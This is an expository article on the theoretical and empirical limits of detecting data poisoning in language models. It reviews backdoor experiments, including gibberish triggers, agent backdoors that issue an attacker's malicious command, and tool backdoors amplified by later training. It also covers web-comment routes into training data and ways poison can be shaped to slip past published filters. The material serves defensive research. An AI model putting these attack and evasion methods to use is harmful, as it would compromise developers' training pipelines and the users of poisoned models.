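# Mathematical limits on defending language models against data poisoning

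## What is data poisoning, and what would it take to filter it out?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the data it learns from. The attacker adds or alters training examples, the developer unknowingly trains on them, and the finished model behaves in a way the attacker chose. The idea is older than language models. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. In 2016, Microsoft took down its Twitter chatbot Tay after users poisoned it through their conversations in less than 24 hours.

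The obvious remedy for data poisoning is to find the bad examples and remove them before training. Whether this can work is partly an experimental question and partly a mathematical one. NIST notes that most defences in use are based on experience rather than proof. Theorems that limit what such defences can achieve have begun to appear. They assume different attackers and defenders, and even define a defence differently, so the terms need defining first.

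### Where the data comes from

A language model starts out as a network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, using an enormous quantity of writing. Olmo 3 is a useful example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data and code for every stage of this family of models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens from a pool of over 9 trillion, which included web pages, scientific PDFs, code and encyclopaedia articles. A shorter "midtraining" stage used 100 billion tokens in about 236 million documents, mostly to improve mathematics, coding and question answering. Commercial developers reveal less, but their data looks similar. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, reports more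 than 10 trillion tokens of text and lists public web archives, code repositories, licensed collections, pages from the company's own crawler and text that other models wrote.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains the further stages that turn it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on instructions paired with suitable responses. Next, people pick the better response in each of a set of pairs. The developer trains a separate "reward model" to predict those choices, then adjusts the language model to score highly on it. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on the comparisons directly, without a reward model.

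Anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of reaching the pretraining data. Some outsiders also contribute data to later stages, although *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) states that poisoning those stages requires access to the developer's pipeline, which arbitrary web users lack. Organisations typically gather instruction data from crowd workers and open-source contributors, and the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such data is hard to vet. Anthropic may train on the chats of users who allow it and on the feedback they send. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models also mentions crowd workers who select preferred responses. An employee or supplier could tamper at any stage.

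Below, poison always means training examples that an attacker added or altered. Some researchers also use "poisoning" for attacks in which someone tampers with the training procedure or supplies a ready-made malicious model. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls these attacks "model poisoning" to try to avoid confusion. The distinction matters a great deal for the theory because someone who controls the training procedure can put things into the weights that no set of training examples would.

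### Poison, backdoors and trigger rules

Suppose a film magazine fine-tunes a language model to sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable. A prankster secretly adds training reviews that mention a lighthouse and marks them all favourable, even the scathing ones. The trained model sorts ordinary reviews correctly, but it marks any review that mentions a lighthouse as favourable.

The extra reviews are the poison. The planted behaviour is a backdoor, meaning that it appears only when the input meets a condition the attacker chose, called the trigger rule. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, calls this rule the verifier and writes it as a function *V*, where *V*(*x*) = 1 if the input *x* sets off the backdoor and 0 otherwise. The trigger can be a single word, but it can also be a sentence structure or a writing style, in which case blocking individual triggers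 achieves little because the attacker can always write another.

Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the model shows the planted behaviour. A model can have a high rate without having learned the trigger rule. For example, a model that called *every* review favourable would score 100% on lighthouse reviews, so Kaneko also requires normal behaviour on inputs that do not meet the rule.

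Some poisoning attacks make the model worse overall, for instance by swapping labels at random. These attacks are usually easy to notice because accuracy drops. Others leave the model competent but shift its behaviour everywhere, for example by making it praise one studio's films in every conversation. This behaviour appears in ordinary use, so a tester who looks for it has a fair chance of finding it. Narrower attacks change the answer on a few chosen inputs, such as reviews of one particular film. A backdoor is harder to notice than any general shift. Souly and colleagues (2025) observe in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the usual tests can miss a backdoor entirely because they do not contain the trigger.

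The scathing reviews marked favourable are "dirty-label" poison: the label is wrong, and a careful reader could catch each one. The prankster could instead submit only favourable reviews that mention a lighthouse, all correctly marked. This is "clean-label" poison. Each example passes inspection, but nearly all the lighthouse reviews in the file are now favourable, so the model learns to associate lighthouses with favourable reviews. NIST reports that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples. The distinction fits fine-tuning data best, because pretraining text has no separate labels and the next token serves as the label.

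### What a filter has to get right

A data filter is any procedure that decides, before training, which examples to keep. Developers already use filters, mostly to select for quality. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the filter drops the lowest-scoring 40% of the web text and repeats the best 5% seven times. Such a filter isn't designed to detect malicious text, and it could amplify well-written poison, because a poisoned page in the top 5% would enter the training set seven times.

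A filter's detection rate, *d*, is the share of poisoned examples it removes, and its false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of clean examples it removes. Judging a filter requires both rates, since a filter that discards everything has a perfect detection rate. If *k* of *N* examples are poisoned, the filter misses (1 − *d*)*k* poisoned examples and removes *f*(*N* − *k*) clean ones.

Even an accurate filter discards many clean documents when the dataset is as large as a language model's. Suppose 250 poisoned documents, about the number that Souly and colleagues found sufficient for a backdoor, are among the 236 million in Olmo 3's midtraining set. A filter with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would catch all but two or three of them. It would also discard 2.36 million clean documents, so only about one in 9,500 discarded documents would be poisoned, and there would be too many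 to check by hand.

Losing 1% of the data might be bearable if the loss fell evenly, but it may fall more heavily on some sources than others. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for multimodal training data, warns that unequal removal rates across sources can change the make-up of the remaining data. It also warns that removing someone's data does not prove that person meant harm.

### Four different aims

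"Defending against poison" can mean any of these:

1. telling *that* a dataset contains poison;
2. telling *which* examples are poisoned;
3. removing the effect from a model after training;
4. training a good model despite the poison.

These tasks are easy to confuse, and succeeding at one does not accomplish the others. Suppose the magazine's records show that it collected 10,000 reviews, but the file holds 10,100 because someone has added 100. The magazine now knows that the file is poisoned, but not which reviews were planted. If it deletes 100 reviews at random, it will remove about one planted review on average.

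A day after training finishes, the prankster confesses and lists all 100. The magazine now knows exactly which examples are poisoned, but deleting them from the training file doesn't change the weights of the trained model. The magazine can retrain its small review sorter in an afternoon, but retraining a large model is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days on 1,024 processors to train their 32-billion-parameter model, which they estimate cost $2.75 million.

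Now suppose nobody discovers the prank, and the magazine only wants a typical star rating from the file, so it takes the median. The 100 planted ratings, however extreme, can shift the median by at most 50 places in the sorted list of the 10,000 honest ones. The result is close to right, even though the magazine hasn't detected any planted ratings or identified who planted them.

Real defences divide in the same way. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) aims only at removal, which it compares to washing your hands, since that gets rid of germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none. The approach is inspired by an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo *n* (clock arithmetic) but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find *x* + *y*, pick a random number *u*, have the program compute *x* +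 *u* and *y* − *u*, and then have it add the two results. The chance that any of these three steps goes wrong is at most 45%, so a majority vote over many choices of *u* is almost certainly right, even if the program always gets *x* + *y* wrong when asked directly. This method depends on knowing how addition behaves. The paper's guarantees for models likewise require the correct answers to lie close to a known kind of function, such as a linear function or a polynomial, and it is not obvious that open-ended text does.

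Filtering out poisoned data and training well despite it are closely related problems. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) proves that, in one formal model of backdoor attacks, the two are nearly equivalent statistically, so a solution to either yields a solution to the other. The filter in that theorem only has to find enough of the poisoned examples, not all of them, for a training method built to withstand the trigger to succeed on the remaining data. The equivalence extends to computing time only if that training method runs efficiently.

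Kaneko studies another goal, reconstructing the trigger rule, and distinguishes it from detecting that a backdoor exists, finding one input that triggers it, and removing the behaviour.

### How to read an impossibility result

An impossibility theorem assumes fixed rules for what the attacker and defender can do, and a small change to those rules can remove the impossibility.

*Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) gives a clear example from control theory, where engineers use recorded measurements to steer a machine. It proves that an attacker can alter one system's records so that they exactly match a dataset free of any attack. Any procedure the defender uses must return the same verdict on identical data, so it cannot certify whether an attack took place. The film magazine has the same problem, because a file full of glowing lighthouse reviews could come from a prankster or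 from a year with a wonderful film about a lighthouse.

This limit is information-theoretic, so it holds however much computing power the defender has. The file does not contain the information needed to tell whether it was poisoned. The theorem is also a worst-case result, showing that *some* poisoned dataset is indistinguishable from a clean one. A careless attacker may well produce one that can be distinguished. Outside knowledge, such as an assurance that a long enough stretch of the recording is free of attacks, could make detection possible again, but knowing the maximum number of corrupted channels is not enough.

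With a computational limit, the information is there but nobody can extract it in feasible time. Similarly, a person could open a padlock with a hundred dials if they had time to try every combination. These limits usually rest on a cryptographic assumption. For example, Goldwasser and colleagues start from the undetectable backdoors from 2022, which a defender could find if they could break standard encryption.

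The order in which the attacker and defender move can also matter. "For every filter, some attack succeeds" is a much weaker claim than "one attack defeats every filter". Suppose each filter inspects one half of a file perfectly and ignores the other. An attacker who knows which half is inspected can always hide the poison in the other, but no single hiding place defeats every such filter. If the defender picks the half by coin toss after the attacker has committed, the filter catches a lone poisoned example half the time. Against web-scale poisoning the defender does in a sense move last, since the poison is online before the filter runs. That advantage shrinks if the attacker knows the filter in advance, which is possible when developers publish their pipelines, as Olmo's did. The identical datasets from control theory give the stronger kind of result, so the order of moves makes no difference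 there.

Filtering out poison also depends on what the defender knows or can assume. Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a backdoor trigger is fundamentally indistinguishable from features already in the data. Their method for finding poisoned examples therefore assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature there. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) presents a practical test for poison that requires some data known to be clean, but leaves open how much is necessary. Kaneko assumes that the defender can inspect the model's weights (white-box access) and has inputs correctly labelled as triggers or non-triggers. A defender who has never seen the trigger in action may not have such inputs.

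Whether a defence is possible can depend even on who picks the test input. In the setting Goldwasser and colleagues study, nature determines the correct answers, the attacker chooses which input to corrupt, and the defender can query the model but not look inside it. They contrast this with a 2024 paper by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, in which the attacker chooses the function the model should compute, the input is drawn at random, and the defender sees the weights. A defence can exist in one of these settings and be impossible in the other without either theorem being wrong.

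## How few poisoned documents must get through for an attack to work?

A filter that removes 99% of poisoned documents may not stop an attack that needs only a few, because the attacker can submit 100 times as many to make up for the losses. Researchers used to state the amount of poison an attack needs as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that would be 10 billion poisoned tokens, more than most attackers could hope to place.

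### The 250-document result

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published experiments that challenged this way of measuring. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest of these were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, were trained on either half or twice that amount per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions.

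The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw a rare trigger phrase. To test it, the researchers gave each model 300 snippets of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. At a perplexity of 50, predicting each token is on average as hard as guessing among 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size, while attacks with 100 documents never succeeded.

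Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. If the attack's success had depended on the poisoned share of the training text, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to achieve the same effect on the largest model.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, a backdoor that switched the model's answers into German passed 80% success somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. For another model, Llama 3.1 8B, Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the attack success rate with *k* poisoned examples among *N*:

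success rate ≈ 0.86 / *N*ᶜ, where *c* = 0.86ᵏ

As *k* grows, *c* shrinks towards zero and *N* stops mattering. With 20 poisoned examples, the formula gives a 61% success rate in a dataset of 1,000 and 49% in one of 100,000. With 40, it gives 85% and 84%. Other formulas could fit the same measurements, so this one is unreliable for datasets far larger than those tested.

The figure of 250 isn't fixed either. In one fine-tuning experiment, the number of examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, to a sixteenth of its original value. The 250 figure is also for making models output gibberish, a low-stakes behaviour that researchers chose partly because they can measure it straight after pretraining. Anthropic cautions in its summary of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger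 models or more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety rules.

### Surviving the later stages of training

Most people never use a model straight after pretraining, so a backdoor planted at that stage has to survive the later training that turns the model into an assistant. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested whether backdoors survive in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation.

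Three of the study's four attacks had a measurable effect on the finished model, making it produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions, or favour a chosen product or false fact. The fourth, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect. The gibberish backdoor was by far the most robust. It worked on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, and it persisted when the researchers cut the poison to 0.001% of the training data. Every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the data always changed together, and the results can't show which of the two determines whether an attack works.

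One likely reason the harmful-request backdoor failed is that safety training targets that behaviour. Souly and colleagues saw something similar in a model with a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Fine-tuning it on 2,000 German questions with English answers reduced the attack success rate almost to zero. A developer can't count on this if nobody thought to train against the planted behaviour.

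Running an attacker's command on a user's computer is one such behaviour. For *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, researchers from UC Berkeley, the University of Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the Qwen3 design. The main experiments used 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poison. The researchers then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that carries out tasks by issuing commands. In the most successful version of the attack, the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could easily appear in an innocent request.

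With the largest model, the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 runs on 92.7% of test prompts. This is a sensible measure for an attacker who can try many times and needs only one success. On a single try, the success rate was 50.9%. When the trigger was a rare string hidden in material attached to the request, the two rates were 10.5% and 1.8%. On ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned agents never produced the command after this training, and they performed as well as clean ones.

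This attack also needed far more than 250 documents. The 0.1% came to roughly 500,000 documents of about 200 tokens each. With only 250, the finished agents never produced the command. With 2,500, they produced it for at most 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 tries succeeded. Those 2,500 documents have slightly more tokens in total than the 250 longer ones in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The 250 figure therefore applies to a simple gibberish backdoor, and more complicated behaviours may need much more poison.

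Later training can also make a backdoor stronger. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) describes a backdoor, planted during fine-tuning, that led models to consult an outside tool controlled by the attacker. It succeeded at most 0.2% of the time at first, so a developer who tested for it after fine-tuning would have found almost nothing. The reinforcement learning that followed was entirely clean, but it rewarded correct answers, which the tool could supply, and so taught the models to consult the tool more. The backdoor's success rate rose to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in the training data.

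### From a web page to the training set

In the pretraining experiments above, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. A real attacker has to publish it and hope that it gets in. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the odds for one route, public comments on web pages. Its method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the chances that a page has comments, that a comment survives when software extracts the page's text, and that the page then passes the developer's filters.

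The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the data for language models, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid posting poison on real sites, they replaced comments in saved pages with short questions and answers. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of these. The researchers then applied three filters from Olmo 3's data pipeline. Rules on things like length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, a check for English let through 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality filter let through 47.1% of what was left, so 5.5% passed all three. Multiplying the rates for comments, extraction and filtering (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) suggests that about 0.13% of pages could carry a poisoned comment into the training data.

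At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training set. Most of the attempts would fail because the page has no comments. If the attacker tried only pages with comments, and every site allowed them to post, the number would be about 6,300.

The filters removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages that reached them and 92.8% of the pages that still had their original comments, so they barely distinguished between the two. They filtered on the quality of whole pages, which the planted comments changed little.

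Graf and colleagues used a simulation and one public pipeline, so the odds for a commercial developer's data could be quite different. Combining their odds with the 250-document threshold also favors the attacker, because the planted comments averaged only 37.5 words, while the documents used to establish the threshold averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. This step removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two thirds of the claims designed to change a model's opinions.

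Poison that reaches the training set may still have little effect on the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival. When this text made up 0.1% of the tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the chosen company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Clean fine-tuning cut that gap from 19 percentage points to less than 3, and the larger models lost more of the effect than the smaller ones. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, however, attack success rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%, so bigger models are not consistently easier or harder to poison.

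### What a 99% filter achieves

Suppose an attack works if 250 poisoned documents reach the training data, and the developer's filter catches a fraction *d* of poisoned documents. The attacker must then submit about 250/(1 − *d*) documents. That is 2,500 for a 90% detection rate, 25,000 for 99% and 250,000 for 99.9%.

If the 25,000 poisoned documents are mixed with a billion clean ones and the filter has a false alarm rate of 1%, it flags 24,750 poisoned documents and 10 million clean ones. Only about 0.25% of the flagged documents are poisoned, and nearly all are clean, as in the earlier Olmo 3 example.

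Clean documents outnumber poisoned ones by 40,000 to one, so the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.0025% for even half of the flagged documents to be poisoned. False alarms are also a problem in practice. Zhang reports that when language models audited for the tool backdoor, only 4.5% of their alarms were correct, even after repeated improvements to their instructions.

The filter would still make the attack much harder. If it caught 99% of the poison that passed the earlier filters in the pipeline Graf and colleagues studied, it would raise the number of random pages needed from about 190,000 to 19 million. A batch of 25,000 related documents may also be easier to notice than a batch of 250.

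However, this calculation assumes that every poisoned document has the same 1% chance of getting through. An attacker who can run the filter beforehand may find a kind of document that it usually misses and submit only that kind, so a few hundred could be enough. Graf and colleagues assume that attackers can do this with filtering tools that developers have published. A detection rate measured on poison that wasn't chosen to evade the filter may therefore be a poor estimate of how much of this poison the filter would catch.

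### Count or share?

The numbers are very different if success depends on the share of documents that are poisoned rather than on a fixed number of them. For the same billion clean documents and the same filter, the table compares an attack that needs 250 poisoned documents with one that needs poisoned documents to make up 0.1% of those left after filtering.

| | 250 documents needed | 0.1% share needed |
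|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents that must get through | 250 | about 1 million |
| Poisoned documents to submit | 25,000 | about 100 million |
| Share of flagged documents that are poison | about 0.25% | about 91% |
| Effect of doubling the clean data | none | attacker must submit twice as many |

An attacker who needed a 0.1% share would have to submit about one document for every ten clean ones. Anybody who opened a few of the flagged documents would see that something was wrong. The developer could also dilute the poison with more clean data, which achieves nothing if only the count matters. (Certificates, the mathematical guarantees discussed later, are likewise stated as a number of poisoned examples.)

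When the trigger is rare, the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share of the training data, because clean documents do not contain the trigger. In training, each document shifts the weights towards predicting its own text. Training on a clean page about gardening therefore does not directly teach the model to stop producing gibberish after a trigger the page does not contain. The model learns what follows the trigger only from the poisoned documents, where it is always gibberish.

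The film magazine's prankster has a harder task, because some honest reviewers mention lighthouses too. If 1% of honest reviews do, doubling the number of honest reviews doubles the number that mention lighthouses, and the prankster needs twice as many planted reviews to keep the same share. If the trigger is a nonsense word that no honest reviewer uses, every review containing it is planted, however large the file grows. On this account, the attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the examples that contain the trigger. For a rare trigger that share is always close to 100%, so the size of the rest of the dataset hardly matters.

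This is only an approximation, because clean data has some effect on a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that the attack success rate slowly declined when they continued pretraining on clean text. But clean data can also help the attacker. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating an automated grader, all of which came with an instruction that passing the grader was the only goal. The model then gave misaligned responses 7% of the time, about as often as before. When the researchers mixed in clean examples without the instruction until only 20% of the data was poison, the rate of misaligned responses with the instruction present was 16%.

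The proposed explanation is that when every example contains the trigger, the model tends to associate the bad behaviour with the task. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which makes the trigger a better predictor of it. The experiments used small models and specially constructed datasets, but they show a problem for filters, because a group of examples can seem harmless when tested alone and still create a backdoor once the developer combines it with clean data.

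The number of poisoned documents also doesn't predict success in every experiment. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, each model was trained on an amount of text suited to its size. With 50,000 documents containing the rare trigger, the attack succeeded on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. These rates differ widely, though each comes from a single run and results vary a good deal from run to run. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), which covers training on controlled shares of gibberish and language-switching text, reports that sensitivity to poison depends on the model's size and how far training has progressed. Success can also depend on the poisoned share of the training data, as it does for Phantom Transfer, an attack discussed later with the filter experiments.

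## Can a filter recognise poison without knowing what clean data looks like?

The calculations so far took a filter's detection rate as given. The highest rate a filter can reach depends on what the defender knows about clean data, and a defender who knows nothing about it can't separate poison from honest opinion.

### One file, two explanations

Suppose a developer collects a million documents that each judge the same film studio, and 50.5% of them praise it. Perhaps nobody has tampered with the data, and 50.5% of honest writers like the studio. Or perhaps honest opinion is evenly split, but the studio's publicist planted 1% of the documents, all of them positive. The honest 99% then contribute 49.5 percentage points of praise and the publicist contributes one, for the same total of 50.5%.

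If the publicist's documents read like honest praise, both histories produce the same kind of file, so a filter has to treat them alike, as with the identical records from control theory. Anything the filter removes is a false alarm if no documents were planted, but removing nothing lets in 10,000 planted documents if the publicist was at work. Collecting more data doesn't help, since even a billion documents would only give a more precise estimate of the share that praise the studio, which is 50.5% in both histories.

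Now suppose the developer learns from a trustworthy survey that honest opinion is evenly split. In a clean file of a million documents, the number of favourable ones would typically differ from 500,000 by about 500 through chance. This file has 5,000 too many, so something is almost certainly wrong. But of the 505,000 documents that praise the studio, only 10,000 came from the publicist. Each therefore has about a 2% chance of being planted, and nothing in the text raises or lowers that chance.

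Deleting all the favourable documents would remove the poison along with half of the clean data. Deleting 10,000 of them at random would restore an even split but remove only about 200 of the publicist's documents. That might satisfy a developer who cares only about the balance of opinion. It would be nearly useless if the planted documents also carried a backdoor, because about 9,800 of them would remain.

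### Judging documents one at a time

Even if the defender knows exactly how likely each possible document is to appear in the clean data and in the poison, there is a limit on any filter that judges each document on its own.

Take any set *A* of possible documents, such as all those that mention a lighthouse. A clean document falls in *A* with probability *P*(*A*) and a poisoned one with probability *Q*(*A*). The total variation distance between clean and poisoned documents is the largest gap that any choice of *A* can produce:

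TV(*P*, *Q*) = max over *A* of |*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*)|

The distance is 0 if the two kinds of document follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. A filter that judges documents singly amounts to a set *A* of documents that it removes. Its detection rate *d* is therefore *Q*(*A*), its false alarm rate *f* is *P*(*A*), and

*d* − *f* = *Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*) ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*)

The same limit applies to a filter that makes random choices, because it is an average of deterministic filters. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) derive the same inequality for telling machine-written text from human writing. They also note that the detector that flags every text more probable under *Q* than under *P* always attains this limit.

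If the distance is 0.02, a filter that discards 5% of the clean data catches at most 7% of the poison. An attacker who needs 250 documents to get through would have to submit 269.

The bound can also be higher than any filter can achieve. In the studio example the distance is 0.5, because all of the planted documents are favourable and half of the clean ones are. At a 5% false alarm rate, the bound on the detection rate is 55%, but the best achievable rate is 10%. A filter that can't tell planted praise from honest praise discards the same share of both, and discarding 10% of the honest praise removes 5% of the clean documents. Only a filter that removes all of the praise and nothing else reaches the bound, and it discards half of the clean documents.

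Attackers can try to shrink the distance by making poison look more like clean data. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), which proves a similar limit for text detectors, points out that someone with a better language model can imitate human writing more closely. A poisoner could do the same, but the poison also has to teach the model something, which can make it easier to distinguish. For example, if every poisoned document contains a nonsense word that no honest writer uses, the distance is 1, and a filter that removes documents with that word is perfect. But the defender has to know the word to build that filter. The bound assumes that the defender already knows what the poison looks like, and finding that out is usually the hardest part.

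### Judging them together

A small distance matters less if the defender can examine many documents at once. Chakraborty and colleagues consider a social media account that may belong to a bot. The defender may learn almost nothing from one post, but the distance between collections of posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. The number of posts needed grows with 1/δ², where δ is the distance for a single post, so a distance of 0.02 requires on the order of 2,500 posts.

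That calculation requires every post to come from the same source. A poisoned training set is a mixture, and if 1% of it is poison, the distance between the mixture and clean data is only 1% of the distance between poison and clean data. A distance of 0.02 becomes 0.0002, and 1/δ² rises to 25 million. Even if the test succeeded, the defender would learn only that the dataset contains poison, not which documents are poisoned. A developer who knows which documents came from the same contributor can judge each source separately, which is one reason to keep provenance records.

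Statisticians have worked out when it is possible to detect that a sample contains a few unusual items and when it is possible to tell which ones they are. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) studies a large sample in which most values follow the standard bell curve and a small fraction may follow a copy of it shifted upwards. The sample falls into one of three regions, depending on the size of the fraction and of the shift. In the first, no test can reliably detect that there are any shifted values. In the second, a test can show that shifted values exist, but nobody can reliably say which they are. In the third, it is possible both to detect and to estimate them.

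To see how this applies to filtering, imagine that a filter gives each of a million documents a suspicion score. Clean scores are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and 250 poisoned documents have scores centred on 3. A clean file would have about 32 scores above 4, while this one has about 71. The excess is roughly seven times the usual chance variation, so the developer can be confident that the file contains poison. Removing it is harder:

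| Remove every score above | Poisoned documents caught, of 250 | Clean documents lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 32 |
| 3 | 125 | 1,350 |
| 2 | 210 | 22,700 |
| 1 | 244 | 158,600 |

A developer might well accept the third row, but even the last one lets some of the poison through.

Donoho and Jin's test, higher criticism, compares the number of scores above each of many cut-offs with the number that clean data would produce, and finds the largest excess relative to chance. In very large samples it succeeds wherever the best possible test would, even if the defender doesn't know how many scores are shifted or by how much. But the defender must know the distribution of clean scores. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes later work that assumes this distribution is symmetric instead of requiring it to be known.

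Joint tests also fail when there is too little poison. If the publicist planted only 250 documents among a billion, the expected number of favourable documents would rise by 125, but the actual number would typically vary by about 16,000 through chance alone.

### A defender who knows clean data exactly

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that a defender may be unable to detect poison even if they know the clean distribution and the poison has to look very different from it.

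In this setting, a coin toss decides whether a dataset of *N* examples is clean or has poison mixed in. The detector receives the dataset and the exact clean distribution, and must classify the dataset as clean or poisoned. The poison must be at a total variation distance of at least 1 − β from the clean data, where β can be as small as 0.001. A good detector must work for *every* pair of clean and poisoned distributions that meets this condition, because the defender doesn't know what the attacker will do.

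The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no detector can guarantee better results than a coin toss if there are infinitely many possible examples. The same limit applies to detectors with less information, such as one that receives only the trained model and some clean samples. Pichler and colleagues extend the result to judging whether a single input carries a trigger.

The proof is easiest to follow with lottery tickets. Suppose clean data consists of tickets drawn at random from an enormous number *K*. The attacker secretly chooses a list of *M* tickets, a thousandth of the total, and draws the poison only from this list. The distance between the two distributions is then at least 0.999. But the attacker chose the list at random, so a ticket on it looks like any other. The defender's only clue is that poisoned tickets might repeat more often than they should. If *M* is much larger than *N*²,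 there will probably be no repeats, for the same reason that a small group of people probably has no shared birthdays. The chance of a wrong verdict is at least

½ exp(−*N*² / (*M* − *N*))

which approaches ½ as the number of possible tickets grows. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector is in use, because on average the random list defeats all of them. Choosing a detector after the attacker has moved therefore doesn't help, unless the defender somehow learns the list.

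One exception is when the poison never overlaps with clean data (β = 0). A defender who knows the clean distribution can then reject any example that clean data could never contain. This isn't much help with language, because almost any string of words could appear on a legitimate web page.

The other exception applies when the set of all possible examples, which Pichler and colleagues call the alphabet, is finite. The bound on the error then gives a minimum dataset size. For a large alphabet, this is roughly √(β|𝒳| ln(1/2α)), where |𝒳| is the number of possible examples and α is the error the defender will tolerate. With β = 0.001 and an error of 10%, the minimum is about ten examples for a small table of flower measurements, a billion for a table of census records, and 10⁹⁴² for greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. For text with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the minimum is about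 127 billion examples even if each is only five tokens long. For documents of 200 tokens, it is a number with 499 digits, far more examples than anyone could collect.

When the alphabet is small enough, a simple detector is guaranteed to work. It counts how often each possible example occurs and raises an alarm if the counts are too far from the clean distribution. For the studio file, the alphabet has a size of two if the developer records only whether each document is favourable. With a million documents, 1% of them planted, the detector's chance of error is guaranteed to be below 2 in 100,000.

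The developer made that problem easy by ignoring nearly everything in the documents. Any workable detector also has to reduce the data to a summary, and it will miss poison that leaves that summary unchanged. Pichler and colleagues give an example in which the data are points on a plane and the detector checks how they are spread along one direction. An attacker who knows the direction replaces about half of 150 points with mislabelled ones, placed so that the spread in that direction stays the same. This moves the boundary the classifier learns, but the detector's statistical test does not detect the change.

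The paper's positive result applies to defenders who can rule out some pairs of clean and poisoned distributions. If the remaining pairs are limited enough that a general method can learn, from clean samples, to recognise data from elsewhere, then a defender with enough clean samples does almost as well as one who knows both distributions exactly. Pichler and colleagues conclude that designing a universal detector is futile, but they don't deny that detectors can work against particular kinds of attack. They also complain that most published work on defences gives results only for backdoored models and omits how often the defence wrongly flags a clean one.

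### Does poison that works have to give itself away?

The theorem is a weak argument about real attacks because it doesn't require the poison to affect the model's behaviour. For language, the equivalent of the attacker's list would be a random selection of ordinary documents. Nobody could detect it, but training on it wouldn't plant a backdoor. A real attacker has to make the documents share a pattern that the model will learn, and a filter might detect that pattern.

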